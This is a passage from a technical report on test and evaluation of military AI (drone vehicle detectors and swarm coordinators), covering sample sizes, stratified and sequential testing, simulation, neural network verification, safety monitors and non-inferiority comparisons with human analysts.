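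Counting vehicles instead of frames removes most of the problem, but vehicles on one flight still share the light, the camera's focus and the ground below. With ten vehicles per flight and a correlation of 0.2 between their results, the 187-vehicle plan grows to 524 vehicles on about 52 flights. With two vehicles per flight, it needs only 225 vehicles but 113 flights. Testers can estimate the correlation from a few pilot flights and work out which plan is cheaper. Replaying the same video through the same detector adds no information, but repeating the same input can be informative for a language model, whose answers may vary from run to run.

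A test set also becomes less useful as it is reused. Suppose a supplier submits ten versions of a detector to the same 187-vehicle test, and all ten have true rates just under 90%. If their misses were independent, at least one version would pass 64% of the time. Real versions share many of their misses, which lowers that figure, but the supplier also learns from each score which changes helped on those particular vehicles. Developers can so adapt a detector to a test set without seeing any of its pictures. Winning scores in competitions overstate performance for a similar reason. If ten detectors, each with a true rate of 90%, are tested on 187 vehicles, the best score will typically be around 93%.

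The buyer can limit the number of attempts, tell the supplier only whether the system passed or failed, and reserve fresh footage for the acceptance test. In the American procedure, a "trusted agent" helps to maintain the test data, and the Department of Defense expects the independent test set to grow over time.

### The network that learned the weather

Engineers have long told a story about a test of this kind, in which the US Army wanted a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. Researchers photographed woods with and without tanks, trained the network on half the pictures and tested it on the other half, which it sorted perfectly. On new photographs it did no better than guessing. Somebody then noticed that the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks.

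This story is probably a legend. The AI critics Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published a version in 1992. The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many retellings and found no original report. The retellings disagree about the weather, the date and whose tanks they were. Researchers at the electronics company Philco did work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s, but their published account does not include the failure.

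The underlying fault is well documented in medicine. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from American hospitals. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new ones from the hospitals that had supplied the training data. A network could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Since pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others, a network could score well partly by recognising the hospital.

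If the tank researchers had held back 100 photographs for testing, a perfect score would have supported a detection rate of at least 97.7% with 90% confidence, according to the formula at the start of this section. More pictures from the same days would not have helped, because the researchers needed pictures of tanks in sunshine and of empty woods under cloud.

### Easy ground, hard ground

Suppose that 150 of the 187 vehicles in the acceptance test are on farmland and 37 are in woodland, because farmland is easier to book. The detector misses one vehicle on farmland and 12 in woodland. With 13 misses it passes, although it finds only 68% of the vehicles in woodland. If the army will fly over equal amounts of each terrain, as the requirement states, the detector will find about 83% of vehicles in service.

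Stratified sampling avoids this. Testers divide the operational design domain into parts, called strata, decide in advance how many vehicles to test in each, and weight the results by how common each part will be in service. They can then test extra vehicles in rare or difficult strata without distorting the overall figure. A draft standard on the robustness of neural networks from ISO/IEC (2025), the international standards bodies, would require testers to judge each part of the domain against its own threshold, and to set and justify the thresholds before the assessment. It also calls for a justification of how the domain is divided, since a supplier could otherwise draw the boundaries to hide a weakness.

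Separate minimums require many more test vehicles, however. The invented requirement sets a minimum of 80% for each of five vehicle classes in each of two terrains, which makes ten combinations. Under the zero-miss table, each combination needs 11 vehicles, or 110 in all. But a detector that finds 95% of vehicles everywhere would pass all ten tests only about once in 280 attempts, because a single miss in any test means failure. A fairer plan uses 57 vehicles for each combination and allows seven misses. The same detector then passes all ten tests 93% of the time, and one that falls short of 80% in some combination has at most a 9.3% chance of passing that combination's test. This plan takes 570 vehicles, three times as many as the overall test, before any allowance for vehicles that share a flight. A buyer who cannot test that many should set fewer separate minimums and keep the ones that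 matter, such as air-defence launchers in woodland.

Designed experiments help when there are many conditions to test. If testers vary eight factors, including height, light, rain, terrain and camouflage, at two levels each, there are 256 combinations. A standard design tests 16 of them, chosen so that each factor is at each level in eight flights and the other factors are balanced between the two groups. The average difference between the eight flights with camouflage nets and the eight without estimates the effect of the nets. Randomising the order of the flights stops a gradual change, such as dirt building up on a lens, from being mistaken for the effect of a factor.

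The 16 flights cannot separate the effects of every pair of factors. For example, nets may do little harm at noon but a great deal in low sun. Combinatorial testing, which the Department of Defense lists as a suitable method, is designed to find such interactions. For eight factors with two levels each, six well-chosen flights can include every pair of levels from different factors at least once. They may reveal a bad pair, but they give almost no information about how often the detector fails.

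These designs were built for systems whose behaviour changes smoothly between tested points. The behaviour of neural networks often doesn't, and the Department of Defense warns in its guidebook that designed experiments tend to make them look more predictable than they are. It expects testers to need test points that are closer together and cover a wider range, plus a separate search for the worst cases, in which each result determines what they try next. Such a search might start with a lorry that the detector barely found, then vary the sun angle and the net until the detector misses it. The misses are useful to the developers and to whoever writes the operator's warnings, but testers leave them out of the detection rate, as they do with other hand-picked hard cases.

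### Stopping early and counting earlier evidence

A test can sometimes stop early. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, in which inspectors update the result after each item and stop when the evidence is strong enough. To distinguish a true rate of 95% from one of 90%, with both risks at about 10%, the buyer accepts the detector after 41 vehicles with no misses, 55 with one, 69 with two, and so on. The buyer rejects it after four misses among the first 14 vehicles, five among the first 28 or six among the first 42. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about 105 vehicles on average if the true rate is 95% and about 85 if it is 90%, compared with 187 for the fixed test.

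This only works if the parties write the rule down beforehand, because a supplier who may stop whenever the running score looks good will eventually get a good score by chance. The flights also have to mix easy and hard conditions from the beginning, or a detector could be accepted after 41 vehicles, all on farmland. An unlucky test can run well past 187 vehicles, so the range booking needs to include some extra time.

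Earlier evidence can also shorten a test. The Department of Defense tells its operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including the contractor's. *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*, from the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), explains that the planning team must consider all available information. One way to use earlier data is Bayesian statistics, in which the tester starts with a probability for each possible detection rate and updates these probabilities as results arrive.

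If the buyer wants a 90% probability that the true rate exceeds 90%, a tester who starts by treating every rate as equally likely needs 186 vehicles with at most 13 misses, almost the same as before. Suppose the detector has already missed six of 100 vehicles in the supplier's tests. If the buyer gives those results full weight, the tester needs 86 more vehicles with at most seven misses. If the buyer gives them half weight, the tester needs 136 more with at most ten misses.

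The conclusion then depends on how much weight the supplier's earlier test is given. If its 100 vehicles were parked in the open on a clear day and are no guide to the field, the buyer is relying on the 86-vehicle test alone, which passes a detector just under the requirement 36% of the time. Retraining the detector since the earlier test is another reason for a low weight. No formula gives the right weight, so the buyer should agree on it with the independent tester before anyone sees the new results, and show how a lower weight would change the decision.

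### Does the test resemble the field?

A confidence level accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled from the test conditions. If conditions in the field differ from those in the test, researchers call the change distribution shift. Some shifts change only the proportions of conditions that were already tested. Suppose a detector finds 98% of vehicles on farmland and 82% in woodland, or 90% over equal amounts of each. If the army moves to a region that is four-fifths woodland, the same software finds about 85%. A planner can calculate this drop before the move if the test results are stratified, meaning reported separately for each type of terrain.

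Test flights that all took place in summer don't show how the system will perform in snow. ISO/IEC's draft suggests measuring how much performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions and comparing the drop with a limit set in advance. This covers only the unexpected conditions that somebody thought to test. The draft also recommends that developers check the network again after adapting it to particular hardware, because a change in numerical precision can alter its behaviour. A detector that passed its tests on office computers may behave slightly differently on the drone.

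Official methods for judging whether test data resemble field conditions are still immature. DoD Manual 5000.101 suggests measuring how similar the test set is to the training set, and whether features occur together in the test set as they do in the operational environment. Evaluators learn little about performance in new conditions if the test set is too similar to the training set, but if it is too different, the network may fail in uninformative ways. The developmental guidebook says that measures for comparing data with the expected operating environment are generally lacking, and that expert judgement will probably have to suffice early in development. A contract owner should therefore ask who made that judgement and whether they know the operating environment, because the statistics in the test report can't establish whether the data resemble it.

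Testers can simulate conditions that are too dangerous, rare or expensive to stage, and testing a large swarm will probably depend heavily on simulation. The guidebook repeats advice from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, to explore thousands of cases in simulation and then run live tests to check that the simulated and real behaviour match at the extremes. The most faithful simulation runs the system's actual software in real time on simulated sensor inputs. Anything else risks missing important failures, so the contract should give the buyer the rights to use that software.

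The simulation itself has to be tested, and matching individual misses between simulated and live passes is a much harder standard than matching the averages. Testers might recreate 100 live passes in the simulator and find that the detector misses ten vehicles in both versions. The rates agree, but if only one vehicle is missed both times, chance alone would explain the overlap. The simulator would then be reproducing the number of failures but not their causes, and its predictions for fog would be of little use.

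Even if a simulator's results match the live tests well, the match holds only for conditions close to those tests. The guidebook notes that the available validation methods cannot cover conditions where there is no live data and behaviour may change abruptly, which are the ones testers most want to simulate. As with synthetic training images, the network may also react to details that nobody thought to model, such as a few milliseconds of delay. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends that the Pentagon provide common, validated simulation tools to testers and contractors. Programmes would not each have to build their own, but a fault in a shared tool would affect every programme that relied on it.

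Unlike the weather, an opponent can deliberately create conditions that defeat the detector. Suppose the detector finds 95% of uncovered vehicles and 60% of those under a new type of camouflage net, and a tenth of the test vehicles have the net. The overall rate is 91.5%, which meets the 90% requirement. If the enemy learns about the weakness and puts a net on every vehicle, the rate falls to 60%. A larger sample would not fix this, so the buyer needs a separate result for each tactic and a team of testers with the time and motive to invent new ones.

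The American manual requires survivability and lethality tests to include four kinds of attack on AI: poisoning the data, questioning the system to learn about it, deceiving it with altered inputs, and extracting information from it. The success rate from such tests is useful, but it only shows how well one team of attackers did over a few weeks, so it is not an estimate of what a determined army will manage in a year.

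### What American testers have to do, and who checks

DoD Manual 5000.101, issued by DOT&E in December 2024, sets rules for operational testing. Test plans must explain how the training data relate to the test data, identify which data are real and which synthetic, and cover the AI model both within the complete system and when its users operate it. Testers must document unexpected outcomes and build a case for performance across the whole operational space. The February 2025 guidebook, from a different office, advises the engineers who run developmental tests to begin early and keep the results from the whole development history. Neither document sets a standard number of trials or level of risk, so each programme still has to do the calculations in this section.

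Little has replaced them. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists no newer entry on AI testing through April 2026. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) manual *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) took effect in February and covers cyber testing during development.

The larger changes concern the people who apply the rules. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, and the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173, according to GAO figures quoted in an August 2026 letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). Some of the remaining staff took on programmes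 outside their expertise. Although the office tells testers to use all relevant evidence, its staff also lacked access for about two months to the central store of test data, which an outside institute had managed.

The letter's signatories oppose the cuts, and the auditors warn that weapons may now reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The office has had a new director since March 2026 and, according to GAO (2026), was analysing its workforce and workload in June. Congress has required the department to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties.

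Outsiders can also see less of the test results. DOT&E's annual reports, which describe how major weapons performed in testing, disappeared from its website in the summer of 2026. The department said this was to strengthen operational security. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site in mid-August and only the links had been removed. It published its own links to them.

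Pressure for speed has grown at the same time. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, described in Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026), created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by statute, and called for adopting leading commercial models within 30 days of release. Many of the detailed rules in Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so the board could probably waive them. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers were worth removing, but that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it now adopts so quickly.

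*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 audit of projects that included target recognition. Officials told the auditors that projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines closely. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts by February. An allied ministry offered an American detector "tested to DoD standards" should therefore ask for the test plan, the number of independent trials and any waivers.

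## What can be shown about failures too rare to appear in tests?

By the formula in the previous section, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show 99.9% success with 95% confidence. The same arithmetic works for hours of operation. Suppose a contract allows the software that coordinates a drone swarm to send a drone out of its permitted airspace no more than once in 1,000 hours. To show this with the same confidence, testers would need about 3,000 hours without an incident, which would take one swarm flying round the clock about four months. If the contract allowed one such failure in a million hours, the test would take the same swarm about 340 years.

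Some failures that could kill someone, such as a drone crossing a helicopter's path, are too rare to appear in tests. A vehicle detector's misses, by contrast, happen often enough to count.

The best-known target for critical systems on airliners is one catastrophic failure in a billion flying hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. They add that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civil ones, because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, whereas protection from faults favours simple designs. A target a thousand times weaker, one failure in a million hours, would still take 340 years of testing to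 demonstrate.

### The arguments from 1993

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. That is more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

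Engineers can also fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the target this way may still take far too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

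Littlewood and Strigini found similar diminishing returns in tests of a command and control system. The average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Faults that often cause failures show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures, and fixing one of them improves the system very little. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

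Both papers concern conventional software, but their arguments don't depend on a program's internal workings, so they apply equally to a neural network. Extrapolation is even less reliable for a network, because retraining to fix one failure can cause others. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding category of system, but also recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

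### What earlier evidence can add

Code reviews, careful development and the record of similar products also count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining them with tests lets engineers demonstrate more reliability, but still not enough. In 2013 Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out how much it helps to have earlier evidence that the program has no dangerous faults.

Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. A tester who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely should give it only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. If the tester instead began with good grounds for a 90% probability that the program had no dangerous faults, the program's chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours is at least 97%, however often it would fail if it did have such faults. Its chance of never failing is at least 90%, which testing alone could not show.

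The 90% figure is the weak point. Engineers might defend it for a 200-line program that they have checked line by line, but nobody can claim it for a vehicle detector that already misses one vehicle in ten. It is hardly easier to defend for a swarm coordinator with millions of weights.

### How to prove a rule about a neural network

A test covers one input at a time. Formal verification is a mathematical proof about every input in a region, which may contain more inputs than anyone could ever test. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem:

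For every input x in the region X, the output f(x) satisfies the rule ψ.

Verification tools look for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the rule. If a tool shows that none exists, it has proved that the rule holds throughout the region. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on these methods, lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer, which tools usually report as "unknown".

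A toy network shows how all three arise. It has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two neurons. One neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The other outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. Suppose the rule is that the total never exceeds 1.5.

Bound propagation tracks the range of values that each neuron can take. Here each neuron can output anything from 0 to 1, so the tool calculates that the total could be as high as 2 and returns "unknown". The rule is true because the two neurons are never both above 0, but the separate ranges don't include that information. The tool can prove the rule by splitting the region at x = 0. In each half, one neuron always outputs 0, so the total cannot exceed 1. If the rule were that the total never exceeds 0.8, the tool could disprove it with x = 0.9.

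A solver is more exact. It writes an equation for each neuron, adds the opposite of the rule (here, "the total exceeds 1.5") and searches for an input that satisfies everything at once. Each neuron of this type is either on or off, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Solvers can rule out most of these in large groups, but ISO/IEC's *Testing of AI* (2025), a draft standard, notes that the problem is NP-hard, so the running time can increase sharply as networks grow. The best current tools use fast bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

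An "unknown" result usually means that the tool ran out of time or its bounds were too loose, and it doesn't show whether the rule holds. A contract should count it as not proved. Otherwise a supplier with 80 proofs, no counterexamples and 20 unknowns could report that the network obeyed the rule in every case the tool settled.

### Aircraft that must not collide

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table using far less memory. Each network has 300 neurons and takes in five numbers that describe the two aircraft, including their speeds and the distance between them. It then scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict".

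In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University used a new solver, Reluplex, to check these networks against ten rules. Under one rule, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" whenever an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A safety engineer can write this rule because each input is a quantity with a meaning, such as the distance to the intruder. ISO/IEC's 2023 standard gives collision avoidance as an example of a field where engineers can therefore state rules for all the inputs expected in service.

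Four of the rules apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network, which makes 186 checks. The first attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In this year's contest for verification tools, three tools settled all 186 checks within a limit of 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved the rule in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample is valuable to a buyer because it is a specific situation that engineers can replay, and it shows the failure without relying on a statistical sample.

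The 139 proofs leave much unproven. The rule about head-on intruders does not cover one 2,000 feet away. It also concerns only a single piece of advice, so a series of individually reasonable turns could still end in a collision. ISO/IEC describes a "reachability" check that covers whole sequences, but it needs a model of how both aircraft move, and errors in that model could invalidate the proof.

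### What current tools can handle

The table shows some of the contest's results. All the rules except those for ACAS Xu require the network's answer about a particular picture to stay correct when the picture's pixels change slightly.

| Network | Size | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters each | All 186 settled: 139 proofs, 47 counterexamples |
| VGG-16, which classifies photographs | 138 million parameters | 18 proofs in 18 cases |
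| Simplified YOLO, which detects objects | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | 66 proofs in 72 cases |
| Two classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 160 of 200 settled: 127 proofs, 33 counterexamples |
| Three road-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 36 counterexamples in 45 cases, no proofs |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tools did better on VGG-16 than on road-sign networks about a hundredth of its size, partly because some of the VGG-16 rules allow changes to only a few pixels. The type of network also matters. ISO/IEC's standard describes methods for several types, including transformers, the design behind most language models, but says attention layers are the hardest part of a transformer to verify. In the contest, one tool reported proofs for all 200 cases on two tiny transformers, and the next best tool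 reported 123. The 200 proofs may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed every case for which they found a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably also have scored 200. The tool that reported 200 proofs received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong or unsupported answers.

Verification tools are software and have bugs of their own. In a competition between such tools, the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track and received one penalty. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months largely with the AI model Claude, received none. A buyer who relies on a proof should ask for a second one from an independently written tool.

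Rounding is a subtler problem. Many tools treat the network's calculations as exact, but the computer on the drone rounds its results, so an output very close to the limit can fall on either side. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one version of the software as the reference to judge such cases consistently. After retraining the network, the supplier also has to repeat the proof, as well as the tests.

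### No formula for a tank

The army would most like to prove the rule "if there is a tank in the image, the detector reports it". Engineers cannot write this rule as a formula over pixel values, for the same reason they could not write low-level requirements for the detector.

Researchers prove a weaker property called local robustness. They start from one image that a person has labelled and show that no small change to its pixels alters the answer. In the contest's YOLO cases, at least one box must still identify the same object. If each colour value in a 52 × 52 picture can stay the same or move one brightness step up or down, such a proof covers about 10³⁸⁷⁰ versions of the picture.

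However, all of these images look like the same photograph. A camouflage net, a cloud or a different camera angle changes the pixels by far more than one step. Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model* that these guarantees hold only in small regions around individual points. A proof for a lorry in one frame does not cover the lorry in the next. A high-definition video frame also has about 770 times as many pixels as the images in the contest.

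Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues tested networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps out of 255 classified 84% of ordinary test images correctly, and a tool could prove the answer robust for 66%. For a similar network trained for eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. An army would rarely accept a detector that misses many more vehicles in return for a guarantee against changes too small to see. The guarantee is more useful if an opponent can tamper with the image data, but an opponent who paints the vehicle itself can change the image by more than eight brightness steps.

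The swarm coordinator is a better candidate for proof than the detector because its inputs are positions, battery charges and the state of radio links. Engineers can write rules about these, such as "never send a drone on a route that needs more charge than it has". A large swarm has so many inputs that the proof tool may return "unknown". Proving such rules would also not show that the coordinator searches the area well.

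### A simple program that limits the network

If engineers cannot show that a network will never give a dangerous command, they can put a safety monitor between the network and the flight controls to block such commands. The monitor is a short conventional program, and engineers can trace every line of it to a requirement, as they could with the battery software described earlier. For the swarm, it might calculate where each drone will be in ten seconds and replace the network's command with one to turn back if the drone would be outside the permitted airspace. Johnson and Butler of NASA argued for this general approach in *Design for Validation*, saying that accurate reliability analysis is feasible only if designers keep the number of interacting parts low.

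The monitor also reduces the testing needed. Suppose tests support a claim that the coordinator gives a boundary-crossing command no more than once in 1,000 hours. Suppose also that analysis of the monitor supports a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000 that it contains any fault that would let such a command through. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that, under certain conditions, engineers can multiply two figures of this kind. Here that gives no more than one crossing in a million hours, a claim that requires about four months of testing instead of 340 years.

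Multiplying failure probabilities is not always valid. Butler and Finelli warned against assuming that separately written programs fail independently, since different programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Rushby avoid that assumption by using the probability that the simple program has no relevant faults, but only a very simple program can support such a claim. The monitor also needs correct information. If it uses the same satellite navigation as the coordinator and an enemy feeds both a false position, the monitor will let the drone cross the boundary.

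British military aviation guidance favours this design. *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment*, a notice issued by the Military Aviation Authority in October 2025, covers AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. That includes the swarm coordinator, but probably not a detector that only draws boxes on an operator's screen. In paragraph 7, the authority recommends that early applications use models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined operational design domain. It also suggests making the AI less critical, for example by adding safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques to bound the overall system behaviour".

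Paragraph 11 concerns uncrewed aircraft that don't go through full certification, and systems that adapt while in use. The authority expects a gap in the evidence if such a system performs a safety function. To compensate, the project may need a "safety net" architecture, manual overrides, kill switches or limits on how the aircraft operates. In paragraph 13 the authority accepts that neither AI systems nor complex conventional systems can feasibly be tested in all foreseeable operating conditions. It therefore wants projects to acknowledge that the AI may behave anomalously, to mitigate this, and to keep looking for evidence against the system's safety once it is in service. The notice is guidance and gives no figure for how reliable a monitor must be.

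A monitor needs a safe action to fall back on, which can be hard to find in war. A drone that turns back may abandon the soldiers it was supporting, and one that lands may let the enemy capture it in working order. Monitors can also intervene when nothing is wrong. If one did so every ten minutes, it would ruin the mission even though it kept the drones inside the boundary, so the monitor needs a limit on false alarms, just as the detector does.

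A monitor can catch some of the detector's false alarms. The drone's height and the camera's angle give the approximate size of an object on the ground, so a few lines of code can reject a "tank" that is 40 metres long. To catch a missed tank, the monitor would have to find the tank itself, which would make it a second detector that engineers could verify no better than the first. Mission planners therefore have to assume that the detector will miss vehicles at about the rate measured in tests, and decide what else will protect the soldiers when it does.

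## How is an AI system compared with the people who do the task now?

If trained analysts find 84% of the vehicles in a set of drone videos, a detector that finds 83% may be a reasonable replacement, even though it misses about one in six. To rely on that comparison, a buyer has to measure the analysts' performance as carefully as the software's.

### What the British rules allow

In paragraph 208 of JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence says that where AI replaces older technology or human decisions, a project "may be able to argue" that the specific risk is no greater than before. It gives the example of vehicle route planning, where the risk of failure should be no greater than when people planned the routes. The wording is permissive, so matching human performance doesn't entitle a supplier to acceptance. The comparison is also of risk, which depends on how bad failures are as well as how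 often they happen, so a route planner that makes half as many mistakes as staff officers may well carry more risk if it occasionally sends a fuel convoy through a minefield.

Paragraph 5 of the Military Aviation Authority's notice on AI says that, before making this comparison, a project that replaces human decision-making must consider whether the existing performance targets are still acceptable. It may be appropriate to demonstrate "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE) performance only if they are. "Globally" presumably means "overall", as in a similar French railway principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. On that reading, the AI could be worse in one respect if it were better in another, and somebody would have to decide which trade-offs are fair.

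The notice probably doesn't bind the buyer of a vehicle detector, but its order of steps is worth copying. An 84% detection rate may have been good enough when the army was looking for supply lorries, but may not be when it is looking for air-defence launchers.

### Who the people are and what they can see

Analysts' scores differ, so there is no single human score to match. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that "human level" often misleads because the people tested come from a narrow group that was easy to recruit. They cite a 2025 review by Kevin Wei and colleagues, which found small samples, different questions for people and models, and scores with no measure of uncertainty.

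Their alternative is to rate each task by the share of the world's population, p, who would succeed at it. The difficulty level is −log(p), so in base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1 and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. Romero and colleagues calibrate the scales with results from school and reasoning tests, and use a language model to estimate how people who didn't take them would have done.

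Comparing an AI system with the world's population is of little use to an army, because most people have never searched drone video and these scales cover only text questions. But a buyer can still place the AI within the distribution of analysts' performance. If analysts' true detection rates average 84% with a standard deviation of 8 points, a detector at 83% is better than about 45% of them, which is more informative for a commander than "slightly below human level".

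The viewing conditions can matter as much as the choice of people. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers two-choice questions about 960 pictures. Volunteers who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 67% right, while those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81%. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 beat the first group and six beat the second. A supplier could therefore describe most of these models as better or worse than people, depending on the viewing conditions it chose for the comparison.

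Few published comparisons of AI systems with people give enough detail for a reader to judge them. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind. Of these, 52 included no human score, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. One report mentioned a time limit.

The screen can also affect how well people score. On a test about small details in large pictures, the published human score is 99%, but volunteers in the new study scored only 61% under the most generous conditions, even with just two answers to choose from. Some of the details may have been too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. A tank 20 pixels long raises the same problem, so analysts in a baseline test need the zoom and full-resolution video they have at work. If they can't have them, the report should say that the display limited their score.

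People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search bags. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The miss rate of a fixed network that examines each image separately doesn't rise in this way. If tanks are rare in real footage, a test in which half the clips contain one will therefore overstate how well the analysts perform, and the supplier would be right to object.

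The baseline should also represent the army's whole procedure. If two analysts normally check each video and each finds 84% of the vehicles, together they would find 97% if their misses were independent. The true figure will be lower, because a well-placed camouflage net hides a vehicle from both analysts, but the detector should still be compared with the pair.

For the drone detector, a fair baseline might use several dozen analysts drawn at random from the units that do the work. They would get the same briefing as the detector on which vehicles count and watch the same footage, most of it empty, at the usual speed and at ordinary points in their shifts. The test report should let an outsider reconstruct all this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reports on AI models' chemical and biological capabilities that also suits this purpose well. It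 covers who took part, how the testers recruited them, how they scored, how their test differed from the AI's, and how the testers encouraged them to make a proper effort. Effort is easy to neglect, but analysts may try unusually hard if they suspect the test will lead to them losing their jobs, or not try at all if they are bored.

### How to show that the AI is no worse

Suppose analysts find 84% of the test vehicles, the detector finds 83%, and the buyer will tolerate a shortfall of five percentage points. This tolerance is called the non-inferiority margin. The buyer has to set it before the test, because anyone who has seen the scores can pick a margin that gives the result they want.

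The detector scored one point less than the analysts, but the true gap could be larger or smaller. The tester therefore calculates a lower bound for the difference, using the detector's score a, the analysts' score h, and n vehicles for each:

lower bound = (a − h) − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n + h(1 − h)/n]

The 1.645 makes this a one-sided 95% bound. The detector passes if the bound lies above −5 points.

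| Vehicles for each | Difference in scores | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −1 point | −5.3 points | Fail |
| 600 | −1 point | −4.5 points | Pass |

The scores are the same in both rows, but the results with 400 vehicles are compatible with a shortfall larger than the buyer will accept, while the results with 600 are not. The buyer's risk, which is the chance that a detector really five points worse than the analysts would pass, is about one in 20.

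The supplier's risk is much higher. A detector whose true rate is one percentage point below the analysts' would pass the 600-vehicle test only 59% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, the test would need about 1,475 vehicles each for the detector and the analysts. A detector whose true rate is two points above the analysts' would need only about 450 each for the same chance of passing.

Testers may instead report "no statistically significant difference" between the AI and people, which is a much weaker finding than non-inferiority. If analysts find 17 of 20 vehicles and the detector finds 13 of another 20, the difference of 20 percentage points is not significant by the usual tests. Testing fewer vehicles makes this result easier to get, whereas it makes a non-inferiority test harder for the supplier to pass.

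Testers can save a lot of flying by showing both sides the same vehicles. Suppose the results for every 100 vehicles look like this:

| | Detector finds | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst finds | 78 | 6 |
| Analyst misses | 5 | 11 |

The scores are again 84% and 83%, but the two sides' results differ on only 11 vehicles in 100, and only those vehicles affect the difference between the scores. A shared set of 186 vehicles is therefore enough for the detector to pass, compared with 466 for each side if they are tested on different vehicles. The shared test needs fewer because the two sides miss many of the same vehicles. If this overlap were no greater than chance, the shared test would need as many vehicles as each side needs in the separate test.

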